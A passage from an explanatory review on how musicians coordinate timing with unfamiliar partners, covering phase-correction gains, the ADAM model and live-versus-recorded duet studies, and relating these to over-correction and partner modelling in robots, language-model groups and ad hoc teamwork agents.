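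Li and colleagues tested this with the nine amateur violinists who joined an unseen duo. Each participant played the melody of the Haydn excerpt at a relaxed tempo, with about 300 milliseconds between notes. Through headphones, they heard another violinist play the same melody in the left ear and an accompanist in the right. The accompanist was always recorded. The other melody player was sometimes recorded and sometimes played live from another booth, where she could hear the participant. The researchers used ten different recordings for each condition so that nobody could memorize one.

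They also changed the rhythm. In half of the 40 trials the accompanist played in step with the melody. In the other half she played a cross-rhythm, in which every other note coincided with the melody and the rest came about 100 milliseconds late.

The violinists' average gain towards each duo member was 0.20, and they did not correct significantly more when the whole duo was recorded. Li and colleagues put the ideal gain at 0.5 with the live melody player and 1 with the recorded duo. Even added together, the violinists' gains towards the two duo members come to only about 0.4. With two recorded partners who kept perfectly together, a total gain of 0.4 would make the variance about 56% larger than the minimum.

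With the cross-rhythm, the violinists corrected less towards the accompanist but about as much as before towards the melody player. Eight of the nine corrected less towards the accompanist when the melody player was live, and four did when she was recorded. It makes sense to rely less on a partner whose timing is hard to judge. But part of the drop could come from the method, because the researchers had to estimate where half of the accompanist's notes would have fallen if she had played in step.

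Li and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of extra correction. One is that players may compensate for an unresponsive partner only when they are aware that the partner isn't responding. The violinists often couldn't tell whether the melody player was live, and their success rate of 60.5% fell to 56.5% when the accompanist played the cross-rhythm. The explanation fits van der Steen and Keller's account if correction is automatic but changing its strength is not. The violinists rated the live player as a more positive influence on their playing than the recorded one, even though they often couldn't identify her.

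Bow slips may also have contributed. Variance in executing the notes lowers the ideal gain, and Li and colleagues estimate that it was at least half as large as the variance from the players' internal timing. They add that amateurs may be less sensitive than professionals to small asynchronies. Four participants corrected more towards the melody player when she was live, at least with the cross-rhythm. The others came closer to the model's prediction, tending to correct more towards the accompanist when the whole duo was recorded.

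With only nine people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The two conditions were fairly similar, since one of the two partners was a recording in both. The duo's gains were also below the ideal, so the live partner may not have given the participants much correction to respond to. The study suggests that people don't quickly and reliably adjust their gains to a partner, but it doesn't show that they never do.

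### Machines that over-correct

Engineers can choose the gain of a partner they build. Fink, Alexander and Janata (2022), in *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)*, built a metronome that shifted its next click by a set percentage of the tapper's last error. Single tappers kept steadier time when it corrected 25% or 50% of the error than when it didn't adapt, but correcting 100% gave no benefit. The model predicts roughly this for a person whose own gain is about 0.5. A machine gain of 0.5 brings the sum to the ideal 1, and a machine gain of 1 brings it to 1.5, which is no better than the person's 0.5 alone. The best setting also depends on what people can hear. At 100%, groups of four did better than baseline if they could hear their own taps, but not if they could hear only the metronome.

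Two machines can over-correct as well. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step aside in the same direction, then both step back. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, calls this a reciprocal dance and points out that it can be fatal for cars, which can't stop or turn instantly. *NH-TTC* (2019), a method for steering robots, was designed with this problem in mind. If each of two robots takes full responsibility for avoiding a collision, both swerve, find the way clear, turn back towards their goals and are on a collision course again.

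The remedy is for each robot to make only half the change it would make alone. This gives much smoother paths and corresponds to two players with gains of 0.5. Robotics researchers had already used equal shares in a method called reciprocal velocity obstacles. The shares can also be unequal, according to *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025), with one robot taking a share α of the effort and the other 1 − α.

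Sources disagree about what happens when the other party doesn't react. According to *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023), the reciprocal method is unsuitable for avoiding obstacles because an obstacle doesn't make its half of the correction. But a robot using *NH-TTC* still finds a safe course after a few steps, possibly because it corrects half of the remaining error at every step, as in the top row of the table. This works if the robot has enough time.

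Language models can over-correct too. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) describes a game designed for people in which each player secretly picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group's numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk, but after each round they all get the same feedback, such as "too low by 30". If three players each add 30 to correct the whole error, the next total is 60 too high, so the error has been multiplied by 1 − 3 = −2.

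*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares groups of language models playing this game with Roberts and Goldstone's human players. When the feedback gave the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, while the models corrected about 139%. After falling 40 short, a human group would typically still be about 9 short, while a group of models would be about 16 over.

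An overshoot of that size would still die away in the linear model, so it can't fully explain why some groups never reached the target. Another reason is that the models almost always changed their numbers. In large groups, no model kept the same number for an entire game, while 19% of people did, which left fewer players to coordinate. Changing numbers matters most near the end, because if two players are together one short and both add one, they are one over, and if both then subtract one, they are one short again.

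Mixing different models made this worse. Groups of two or three agents from a single model solved between 41% and 100% of games when they were told the size of the error, but groups of different models solved only 13.6%. When the mixed groups failed, their final total was off by only about 1.5 on average, which is consistent with agents that keep fixing the same small error. The mixed groups solved 79.5% of games when they were told only "too high" or "too low", so the more precise feedback seems to have lowered their success rate.

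Not every model fails this way. DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning step by step, solved every small-group game with exact feedback, and in groups of four to seven it solved 72%, compared with 64% for people. In a two-player game, its reasoning included the earlier feedback that the total was 34 too low and its own response of raising its number by 17, exactly its share. The other models in the study, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

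Maini and colleagues tried telling the models to react less if the group seemed to be overreacting, but most took longer to finish. Training helped more. They rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, for repeating its previous number when it gave a sensible reason. It changed its number almost every round at the start of training and almost never by the end. Groups often did best with versions from the middle of training, which changed their number in some rounds and repeated it in others.

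Group size affects coordination among language models, as it does in the phase correction model. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents played a version of the same game with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The agents weren't told how many others were playing, so they couldn't work out what share of the error was theirs.

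Identical agents can also fail together without over-correcting. *DPBench* (2026) reports that when Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had to claim shared resources at the same moment, they deadlocked 90% of the time, each waiting for a resource another held. Three rounds of messages beforehand cut this to zero, although a single round made no significant difference. Many AI agents can stop to exchange messages before they act, which musicians can't do between notes.

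These results show that over-correction is a problem for artificial agents, but they provide little evidence about how agents coordinate with strangers. The robots all follow the same rule, which their programmers chose in advance, and most of the language models played with copies of themselves. None of these robot or language-model studies gives one agent a known correction gain and measures how an unfamiliar agent responds.

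### Choosing how strongly to respond

An agent that meets a new partner must choose its gain before it knows the partner's. If the partner's gain could be anything from 0 to 1, choosing 0.5 keeps the sum of the two gains between 0.5 and 1.5, and the variance at most a third above the minimum. A gain of 1 would be perfect with a partner that never adjusts, but if the partner's gain is also 1, the pair never settles. A gain of 0.2 is safe with a very responsive partner but gives 2.8 times the minimum variance with an unresponsive one. The safest first guess for a pair is therefore 0.5, the same number the robot designers arrived at. In a larger team, the agent also needs a rough estimate of how many others are correcting the same error.

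After that, the agent can learn from the timing errors. In the two-player model, the correlation between one asynchrony and the next is 1 − s, where s is the sum of the two players' correction gains. If errors keep the same sign, the partners are together correcting too little, and if the sign keeps flipping, they are correcting too much. The agent can detect either problem without knowing the partner's gain.

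People seem to reduce the size of their corrections mainly when the feedback changes direction. In Roberts and Goldstone's game, players cut the size of their changes by 1.55 on average when the feedback switched between "too high" and "too low", and by only 0.11 when it stayed the same. In Roberts and Goldstone's simulations, agents that reduced their changes only after such a switch took 10.29 rounds on average to find the target, close to the 10.51 that people took. Agents that reduced their changes at random took 12.00.

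Trouble can return if both partners adjust their gains at once. Both might notice that they are overshooting and lower their gains, then notice that they are correcting too slowly and raise them again. *AI-Farol* (2026) describes a similar cycle between a bar that learns what to charge and customers who learn when to come. The bar cuts its price to fill the room, the crowd puts people off, and the bar cuts its price again. When both sides learn slowly, they tend to settle near an equilibrium, but when they learn fast, they can keep cycling indefinitely. An agent should probably correct errors quickly but change its gain slowly, although none of these studies has tested that on AI agents that meet as strangers.

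The arithmetic also applies only where the partners' corrections add up. Two violinists can each make up half of a 40-millisecond gap. But two robots heading toward each other that disagree about whether to pass on the left or the right can't each give way by half, because both would then go straight ahead and collide.

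## How players predict a partner they do not know

When players in a skilled ensemble play a note together, they usually start 30 to 50 milliseconds apart, which is too short a time for anyone to react to a sound. Van der Steen and Keller put the fastest reactions at about 100 milliseconds and the average at about 160. A violinist who waited to hear the cello before starting her own note would be late every time, so she has to predict when the cellist will play.

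This is easy while the tempo is steady, since she can expect each note one beat after the last and correct small errors. But suppose the cellist slows down at the end of a phrase, making each interval 10 milliseconds longer than the one before. The violinist corrects half of each error in her next interval and also lengthens her internal beat by half of it. She still ends up 20 milliseconds early on every note, because it takes an error that large to lengthen her beat by 10 milliseconds each time. If she kept her internal beat the same, she would get further ahead with every note. To be on time, she has to expect him to keep slowing down.

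People do predict changes in tempo. When someone taps along with tones that speed up and slow down, researchers can compare the gaps between taps with the gaps between tones. Someone who is predicting the change matches the current gap, while someone who is following one step behind matches the previous gap. People can do both at once. According to van der Steen and Keller, people with more musical experience predict more, and how much each person predicts helps explain how well two people tap together.

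### Simulating the partner

Keller and his colleagues think that musicians predict each other by silently simulating each other's actions. The idea comes from research on how people control their own movements, which distinguishes two kinds of internal model. An inverse model starts from a result the person wants, such as a loud C, and finds the movement that produces it. A forward model starts from a movement and predicts its result, so that the person can fix a mistake before making it. Keller proposes that musicians also run such models for the partner's part (in AI terms, a partner model), slightly ahead of the sound, and that they may experience this as imagining the next notes.

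*Cortico-cerebellar audio-motor regions coordinate self and other in musical joint action* describes experiments in which pianists played the right-hand part of a duet while a partner played the left. Researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress the brain area that controls the pianists' left hand, which they weren't using. This disrupted their right-hand playing, and the researchers concluded that pianists who had practised the partner's part were simulating it. In a related experiment, the muscles of the resting left hand responded more strongly to brain stimulation when the pianists played with a partner than when they played alone.

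### How ADAM works

Van der Steen and Keller turned this account into a computer model called ADAM, the adaptation and anticipation model. ADAM can play along with a real person, for example by producing tones while the person taps a drum. Its three modules take the times of the person's taps and compute when ADAM should play its next tone.

The adaptation module corrects errors that have already happened:

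next tone = last tone + T + (α + β) × error

new T = T + β × error

Here T is ADAM's internal interval between tones, and the error is how long after ADAM's tone the person tapped. The fraction α affects only the next tone, while β also changes the internal tempo.

The anticipation module predicts the person's next tap by fitting a straight line to their most recent intervals, using at least three, and extending the line by one step. If the last three intervals were 500, 510 and 520 milliseconds, it predicts that the next will be 530.

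The joint module compares ADAM's planned tone with the predicted tap. If the two are close enough, for example because nobody could hear the difference, ADAM plays the tone as planned. Otherwise it uses a default, the interval that one of the other two modules calculated.

Suppose the person in this example started at 0 and made the last tap at 1,530 milliseconds, and ADAM played its last tone at 1,510, 20 milliseconds early. Because α and β are both 0.5, the adaptation module adds the whole error to ADAM's internal interval of 510 and plans the next tone for 2,040. The anticipation module predicts the next tap at 2,060. If the joint module allows a difference of only 10 milliseconds and defaults to the anticipated interval, ADAM waits until 2,060 and plays on time.

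A straight-line prediction works well while a partner is slowing down steadily, but it is wrong when they start to speed up again. For expressive music with more complicated tempo changes, researchers can give ADAM a template of how the partner's tempo will vary.

Van der Steen, Jacoby and colleagues (2015), in *Sensorimotor synchronization with tempo-changing auditory sequences*, tested four versions of the model against people tapping to three sequences with changing tempos. People tapped less precisely when the tempo changed faster or reversed more often. A version that could only correct errors didn't fully explain how precisely people tapped, and adding anticipation improved the fit, especially in the versions with a joint module.

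### When prediction matters

In *Tutorial and simulations with ADAM*, Harry and Keller (2019) had two copies of the ADAM model play together. Each copy had a template that specified either a steady or a changing tempo. When both had the same template, correcting errors was enough for ideal performance, even if the tempo changed. Anticipation mattered when one template specified a steady tempo and the other a changing one.

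This suggests that strangers need to predict more than partners who have rehearsed. Members of an established quartet have already agreed where to slow down, so they have only small errors to correct. Two players who have never met may have learned the same piece with different ideas about its tempo. But the result comes from simulations, and human players may predict even when they don't need to.

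Some researchers think players can anticipate a partner without any model of that partner. They describe each player as an oscillator, something that repeats a cycle, which adjusts its speed to reduce the difference between the partner's current position and its own position a moment earlier. If the delay is 30 milliseconds, the difference disappears when the player's position 30 milliseconds ago matches the partner's position now, so the player is 30 milliseconds ahead. *Effects of individual practice on joint musical synchronization* (Plitchenko, Bégel and Palmer, 2024) describes an experiment that fits this account. When researchers removed the sound of one pianist's part, the other pianist could no longer adjust to it, and the pianist whose part was silent played slightly ahead.

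The two accounts suggest different designs for an AI agent. An oscillator would be easy to build and might be enough for keeping time. But it can't predict that a partner is about to fetch a plate, and most teamwork depends on predictions of that kind.

### When the music is familiar and the partner is not

Ragert and colleagues recorded pairs of unacquainted pianists to find out whether it helps to know a partner's part before meeting them. Each pair played two duets, six times each. Both pianists had practised both parts of one duet at home, but only their own part of the other. The researchers chose obscure nineteenth-century pieces and removed the titles so that nobody could look up the missing part.

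Practising each other's parts made the pianists' fine timing less consistent. Their asynchronies varied more relative to the length of a beat, though the typical size was about the same. Ragert and colleagues suggest that pianists who knew both parts were sometimes earlier than their partners expected and sometimes later, which would increase the variation without making the average asynchrony much larger.

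Body movement showed a different pattern. The researchers attached reflective markers to the pianists and measured how much one pianist's head and torso movements revealed about the other's. When the pianists had practised both parts, their movements were well coordinated from the first take. When they knew only their own parts, coordination started lower and improved over the six takes. They sat facing away from each other, so they could only have coordinated through the music.

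Ragert and colleagues explain both results by what the pianists had learned at home. A pianist who practises both parts learns where the phrases begin and end, which helps with slow movements such as swaying. But she also learns her partner's part in her own style. If she likes to linger on the top note of a phrase, she will expect her partner to linger there too, and he may not. A pianist who has never played the other part has no such expectation.

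The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The timing analysis covers only 14 of the 20 pairs, and a difference in variation as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Neither the median nor the mean asynchrony differed reliably between the two kinds of duet. Coordination in movement and coordination in timing weren't completely separate either, since pairs who moved together more also tended to play together more closely.

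The timing results also don't fit the explanation perfectly. If the trouble comes from expecting the wrong style, it should fade as the pianists get used to each other. Timing did become more consistent over the six takes, but about equally for both kinds of duet, so the gap didn't clearly close. Perhaps six takes were too few. Pianists who learned two parts may instead have spent less time on the one they would play. Asking pianists to practise an unrelated extra part could have tested this.

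### Playing with a recording of oneself

If people predict a partner by imagining how they would play the part themselves, they should find their own playing easiest to predict. Ragert and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Keller and others in which pianists recorded one part of several duets. Months later, the pianists played the other part along with either their own recording or another pianist's, and they kept time best with their own.

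*Temporal coordination in joint music performance* reports that duet partners coordinate better when their natural speeds are similar when playing alone. Similarly, *Listeners are better at predicting speakers similar to themselves* reports that people are better at judging when a speaker will finish if they are listening to themselves or to someone who talks like them.

These findings don't prove that people simulate their partners, and *A conceptual review on action-perception coupling in the musicians' brain* points out that the piano studies didn't test simulation directly. Harry and Keller's simulations suggest a simpler explanation for the results with recordings. A pianist and her own recording slow down in the same places, so she could keep time with it by playing as she always does and correcting small errors. The experiment shows that similar partners are easier to play with, but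 not whether prediction is the reason.

### What the first rehearsals change

Ragert and colleagues' pianists made fewer large timing errors over successive takes, even without talking. They also played faster, which the researchers take as a sign that the pianists had become better at predicting each other and could be less cautious. These gains were similar whether or not the pianists had practised the partner's part, so they probably came from learning how the partner plays.

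Real rehearsals also involve a lot of talk. Ginsborg and Bennett (2021), in *Developing Familiarity in a New Duo*, studied their own first week as a duo of singer and viola player. They rehearsed two unfamiliar songs for about three hours and 24 minutes and talked for half that time. Their most frequent subjects included the words of the songs, memorising, tempo and how to begin an entry. They made many suggestions and rarely disagreed.

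Ginsborg and Bennett studied their own rehearsals and performances as a duo. After each performance, they marked on the score what they had been paying attention to. What they had discussed in rehearsal predicted these marks for a performance ten months later, but not for the two performances at the end of the first week. They conclude that researchers can't assume that what musicians say reflects what the musicians do. With only one duo, the study can't show how typical this is, and they didn't measure timing.

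In an earlier experiment, singers and pianists from established duos worked with new partners. The new duos' behaviour became more synchronous as they rehearsed. Professional duos talked less than student duos and spent more of their time making music. Judging by these studies, talk probably helps new partners settle things they can name, such as the tempo, while they learn each other's fine timing by playing.

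Practising alone with a recording of a partner can also help, if the recording's timing is regular. Plitchenko and colleagues had 25 pairs of trained musicians tap out a simple melody together, then separately with a computer-generated recording of the partner's melody, and then together again. When a quarter of the recording's notes came 30 to 70 milliseconds late, the partners adjusted to each other less afterwards than when the recording was regular. The melody was an even run of eight notes, so there was little personal style for the players to learn wrongly.

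### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

An agent trained by self-play learns every role, but always in its own style, rather like a musician practising both parts at home. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues tested such agents in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The agents did very well with each other and badly with human players, because they acted as if their partners would play as they did. An agent trained with a model of human behaviour, learned from recorded games, worked better with people.

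*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes a simple partner model in which an agent predicts its partner's next move from what it would do in the partner's place. This works only if both have the same abilities and follow the same conventions. Ragert and colleagues think their pianists made the mistake of expecting their partners to play as they would themselves.

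One remedy, now the dominant approach, is to train the agent with a varied population of partners. Designers can include older versions of the agent, which are usually less skilled, or train partners with different rewards so they develop different habits. Some methods search for partners whose behaviour differs as much as possible. The agent then learns a single way of playing that works reasonably well with all of them.

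Such an agent may cope with many strangers without explicitly learning anything about any one of them. That is a reasonable way to start, but a partner's habits are worth learning if the two will work together for more than a few minutes.

### Working out what type of partner it is

An agent can learn about a particular partner by starting with a list of types. Suppose it joins a cook in a kitchen and knows three types of cook. When given a choice, a chopper picks up a vegetable 80% of the time, an all-rounder 50% of the time and a server 10% of the time. The agent first gives each type a probability of one third.

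The agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to do what the partner just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The types start out equally probable, so their starting probabilities cancel out. If the partner picks up a vegetable twice, the agent compares 0.8² = 0.64, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.1² = 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01.

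| Times the partner picked up a vegetable | Chopper | All-rounder | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The agent also needs to know how best to work with each type. In the method Ribeiro and colleagues use, it weights its best reply to each type by the probability that the partner is that type. Suppose it should always fetch plates with a chopper, always chop with a server, and do each half of the time with an all-rounder. After seeing the partner pick up two vegetables, it fetches plates with a probability of 0.71 + 0.14 = 0.85, where 0.71 is the probability that the partner is a chopper and 0.14 is half the probability that the partner is an all-rounder.

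Ribeiro and colleagues designed *RecBayes* for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In their experiments, agents had to gather food or hunt prey together on a grid, and each could see only a few squares around it. *RecBayes* uses a neural network to estimate which known team the agent has joined and what task the team is doing, without being told what its teammates do. On a scale from 0 for an agent that moved at random to 1 for an original team member, it scored above 0.9 in 10 or 11 of 12 settings, depending on how the researchers trained the agent's responses.

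These scores make the agent look better than it was because random agents are slow. On the larger food-gathering grid, with both the team and the task unknown, the team needed about 10 steps with its original member and about 35 with *RecBayes*. *RecBayes* still scored 0.92 because the random agent needed 339 steps.

### When the partner is on no list

*RecBayes* works only with teams it already knows, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Bayes' rule alone cannot show that a partner is none of the known types, because the probabilities of those types always add up to 1. If no type fits, the closest one still comes out as the most probable.

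Suppose the new cook picks up a vegetable 30% of the time, which matches none of the three types. After 100 choices, 30 of them vegetables, the agent will be more than 99.9% sure that the cook is an all-rounder, who would pick one up 50% of the time. More evidence will only make it surer, so it will keep expecting far more chopped vegetables than it gets and keep fetching plates that nobody needs.

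The agent could notice the problem by checking whether the winning type fits what it has seen. A real all-rounder would pick up 30 or fewer vegetables in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 choices. When even the best type is this unlikely to have produced the evidence, the agent should stop trusting its list and either fall back on a safe strategy or start learning about this partner from scratch. A longer list helps, but people vary too much for any list to include everybody.

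In Ragert and colleagues' explanation, the pianist faces an extreme case of the same problem, because her list of partner types contains only herself. She overcomes this by changing her expectations when they turn out to be wrong.

### Learning about the partner directly

Some newer methods generate a way of playing to suit the current teammates and opponents instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use one neural network to produce the settings of another, based on how the other players have been behaving. The agent did better than earlier methods in versions of StarCraft and Overcooked and in Melting Pot, a set of games that mix cooperation and competition. It still learns from a varied pool of partners, so it may struggle with a partner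 very different from all of them.

Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use much simpler models. Their agent helps a simulated person with household tasks such as making breakfast. It predicts the person's next action with small decision trees, based on a few facts such as what the person did last and what they are holding. The first trees need only 1,000 examples, and the agent revises them if the person keeps doing something unexpected. The agent also uses a language model to predict which task will come next.

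With both kinds of prediction, the team needed about 27 steps on average. Without the trees, it needed about 10% more, often because the agent reached for the same object as the person. In one trial, they both went for the cupcake, then the candy bar, then the cutlets. Without predictions of the next task, the team needed about 30% more steps. So in this kitchen, predicting what the household would want next helped more than predicting exactly what the partner was about to pick up. The "person" was another program, though, and real people may be harder to predict.

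Tisnikar and colleagues estimate what a partner is able to do, reasoning that abilities stay the same when the task changes. Someone who never carries the laundry upstairs may prefer other jobs or be unable to climb stairs, and a helper should plan differently in each case. Their method represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities. After each task, it generates hundreds of possible lists, works out how the team would have behaved if each were true, and keeps those that match what happened. Its estimate for each ability is the most common answer among the lists it kept.

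With simulated partners in a tidying task, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. At first the partner had to correct about 75% of the agent's actions. That share fell below 30% with a partner who could do most things and below 5% with one who could do few.

Overcooked was harder. The agent learned to stop assigning its partner jobs the partner couldn't do, but with two of the three kinds of partner it needed correcting about as often as before. It had learned what the partner could do but couldn't predict which of several equally good plans the partner would follow.

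The method did worse still with records of 15 people playing Overcooked, because people rarely follow the exact plan that a computer would choose. For the three kinds of partner, it got 49%, 75% and 46% of the abilities wrong. A second version, which compares the records with many possible plans instead of one, reduced the errors to 29%, 39% and 27%, but it isn't yet very useful. The first kind of partner couldn't handle vegetables, which accounts for three of the ten abilities, so an agent that assumed this partner could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of them.

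The agent in Overcooked resembles a pianist who has learned the partner's part but doesn't know how this partner will play it. These researchers haven't run an AI version of Ragert and colleagues' experiment. They could train some agents in both roles and others in only one, pair them all with strangers, and measure separately how well partners agree on a plan and how often they get in each other's way. If agents resemble the pianists, those trained in both roles will agree on a plan sooner but collide more often.

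## Partners who adapt and partners who do not

In the household and tidying tasks, the agents learned the habits of partners that learned nothing in return, whereas two musicians playing together both adjust. Researchers can test how much this mutual adjustment matters by controlling who can hear whom.

### Who hears whom

In *Follow you, follow me* (2010), Konvalinka and colleagues had pairs of people tap a beat together. As van der Steen and Keller describe the experiment, each pair tried to keep a given tempo under several arrangements. Sometimes both people heard only a metronome, so they could follow it but not each other. Sometimes each heard only their own taps, so neither could adjust to the other. In a one-way arrangement, both heard the taps of just one of them, so only the other person could adjust. In a two-way arrangement, each heard the other's taps, so both could adjust.

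When both partners could hear each other, each followed the other and neither led. If one person left a slightly long gap between taps, the other tended to leave a short gap at the same time and a long one next. Ordinary timing correction produces both effects. Someone who has just tapped late shortens her next gap to catch up, while her partner lengthens his to wait for her. His long gap therefore comes one tap after hers and at the same time as her short one.

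Setzler and Goldstone report that two-way pairs kept better time than one-way pairs. People also kept time with a responsive human about as well as with the metronome, which is a little surprising because a person is less regular than a metronome.

Close timing doesn't by itself show that two people are adjusting to each other. Hasson and Frith point out in *Mirroring and beyond* that two players who hear the same metronome but not each other may be highly synchronized. To find out who is responding to whom, researchers have to check whether one person's timing depends on what the other did a moment earlier.

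### What a partner's response is worth

The phase correction model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. In the model, the variance of the asynchronies is σ² / (s(2 − s)), where σ² is the noise and s is the sum of the gains. Suppose that a person's gaps vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and that she corrects 40% of each error. A metronome adds no irregularity, so σ² is 100 square milliseconds and the variance of the asynchronies is about 156. An equally irregular human partner doubles σ² to 200, but if he also corrects 40%, he raises s from 0.4 to 0.8. The variance is then about 208, compared with about 313 if he did not correct at all.

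| Partner | Partner's irregularity | Partner's gain | Standard deviation of asynchronies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of a person | 10 ms | 0 | 17.7 ms |
| Live person | 10 ms | 0.4 | 14.4 ms |
| Metronome | 0 | 0 | 12.5 ms |
| Responsive computer | 0 | 0.4 | 10.2 ms |

A live partner's timing is less regular than a metronome's, but the partner's corrections make up for most of the difference. In the model, the metronome still has an advantage of two milliseconds, which would be easy to miss in an experiment.

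The bottom row matters most for designing machines because a computer can be both regular and responsive. People usually have to choose between a regular partner and a responsive one, since human partners are irregular and metronomes don't respond.

### Pianists with live partners and ghosts

Tapping is very different from music, where partners also choose their notes. In Setzler and Goldstone's experiment with improvising strangers, each of the 28 jazz pianists played at least three duets with the same live partner and at least three with the same recorded ghost. The pianists knew that some duets would be with ghosts, but not which. The researchers collected 50 live duets and 86 with ghosts, lasting nearly six minutes on average.

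To measure timing, the researchers took every pair of notes that the two pianists began within 100 milliseconds of each other. The asynchronies clustered more tightly around zero in the live duets. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny. The share of note pairs with an asynchrony below any given value differed by at most 2.4 percentage points between the two conditions. Two people playing unrelated music would also sometimes begin notes this close together, so some of the pairs must have been coincidences, which would dilute a real difference.

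The pianists also matched how busily their partners played. The researchers counted each pianist's notes in a moving two-second window and correlated the two counts. The correlation was positive in both conditions but about 0.13 higher in live duets. In the duets with ghosts, the live pianist's activity followed the ghost's more than the reverse, as it should if the method works, because a recording can't respond.

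For harmony, the researchers used a model that scores how stable a group of notes sounds. A C major chord scores 0.65. Adding an F major chord lowers the score to 0.49, and adding F sharp major instead lowers it to 0.13. They then subtracted the average score of each pianist's part alone from the score of both parts together. If one pianist plays C major and the other F sharp major, each part scores 0.65 alone, so the result is 0.13 − 0.65 = −0.52. This "emergent consonance" measures how well the two parts fit together, regardless of how dissonant each pianist's own playing is.

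Live duets scored about 0.011 higher on it, a fiftieth of the clash in that example. The overall consonance of the two parts together did not differ reliably. More consonance isn't necessarily better either, since improvisers often want some tension and the instruction was only to make a compelling piece. The most convincing part of the harmony result is again its direction, since the live pianists fitted their notes to what the ghost had recently played, but not the other way round.

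The pianists noticed a much bigger difference than you would expect from these numbers. Of the 26 whose ratings the researchers compared, 24 found live duets easier to coordinate, 23 thought they were better coordinated, and 21 thought the music was better. The pianists also felt they played more of a supporting role with the ghosts.

Then 122 other people, 21 of them professional jazz musicians and the rest psychology students, listened to 30-second clips. They enjoyed the live duets more and thought them better coordinated, and the professionals' ratings were no different from the students'. The listeners did no better than chance at identifying which clips were live, but they heard the ghost as leading in the duets that had one.

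The listeners' ratings are in one way better evidence than the pianists'. A pianist who suspected that she was playing with a recording might have rated the duet lower for that reason. The listeners couldn't tell which duets were live, so their preference has to come from the music, but not necessarily from the timing and harmony that the researchers measured. A live partner can take up an idea and develop it, and neither measure would capture that.

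A ghost is also an odd partner because its part was recorded in a duet with someone else, so it contains responses to phrases that the live pianist never played. A musician recording an accompaniment for others to play along with would probably leave more room for them. The study therefore shows that a live partner is better than this kind of recording, but it may overstate how much is lost with a steady accompanist.

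### Setting how much the partner adapts

A recording differs from a live musician in many ways, but a computer partner lets researchers change only how much it adapts. Van der Steen and Keller describe experiments in which Repp and Keller (2008) had people tap along with a computer that shifted its next tone by a set fraction of the last gap between tap and tone. The fraction ranged from −1 to 1. At zero, the computer was an ordinary metronome. At positive fractions it moved its tone towards the person's taps, and at negative fractions it moved its tone away from them.

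Timing was steadiest when the computer corrected 30% to 50% of each error, as the model predicts for a person who corrects about half. This agrees with results from Fink and colleagues' adaptive metronome.

A computer that corrects the whole asynchrony only echoes the person's timing, a problem unrelated to the sum of the gains. Its next tone comes one beat after its last tone, plus the asynchrony. Since the last tone plus the asynchrony is the moment the person tapped, the computer always plays exactly one beat after her last tap. If she taps 20 milliseconds late, the next tone is also 20 milliseconds late, and by trying to match it she is adjusting to her own error. A computer that corrects a third of the error keeps two-thirds of its own schedule, which gives her a partly independent beat to follow.

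In *Being and feeling in sync with an adaptive virtual partner*, Fairhurst, Janata and Keller (2013) scanned people's brains while they tapped with computers that adapted to different degrees. Van der Steen and Keller report that a moderately adaptive partner was easier to synchronize with than an overly adaptive one. Areas along the brain's midline, which the researchers link to social processes, were strongly active with the moderate partner. With the overly adaptive one, people relied more on areas at the sides of the frontal lobes, which are associated with deliberate control. Brain activity is indirect evidence about effort, because most areas take part in many tasks, but it is consistent with the timing results.

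Too little adaptation can also make coordination worse. In *Intentionality of a co-actor influences sensorimotor synchronisation with a virtual partner*, people tapped with computer partners whose tempo changed, and did better when the computer adapted moderately than when it adapted only a little. Their timing was also affected by whether the researchers told them they were playing with a person or a computer, but this effect depended on how adaptive the partner was and which kind of partner each participant preferred.

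The negative settings show how far people can adjust. If the computer moves away by half of each error, the person has to correct more than half just to keep the pair together. At −1 she has to correct more than the whole error, which is far more than people usually do. Repp and Keller's participants stayed in time even with these partners, so they must have corrected much more than usual or also changed their internal tempo. With cooperative partners, simulations fitted their behaviour best when their gain stayed constant. This may explain why the violinists who joined a partly recorded duo hardly increased their corrections. A recording does not react to errors, which players can tolerate, while an uncooperative partner makes errors grow until people have to respond.

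When Repp and Keller also let the computer adjust its internal tempo, the tempo was liable to drift. Two people who each take their speed from the other can stay together while both slow down, because nobody is holding the original tempo. Participants had to maintain it themselves. AI agents can similarly drift from the task while agreeing with each other, as when OpenAI's o3 picked up a weaker partner's vague way of giving coordinates in the maze experiments.

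### What people make of a machine that adapts

Researchers have also asked people what these partners are like to play with, often using the mirror game, in which two people face each other and try to make the same hand movements at the same time. In *Playing the mirror game in virtual reality with an autonomous character*, people made circles with their hands for a minute opposite a virtual character that sometimes adjusted slightly to their movements and sometimes did not adjust at all.

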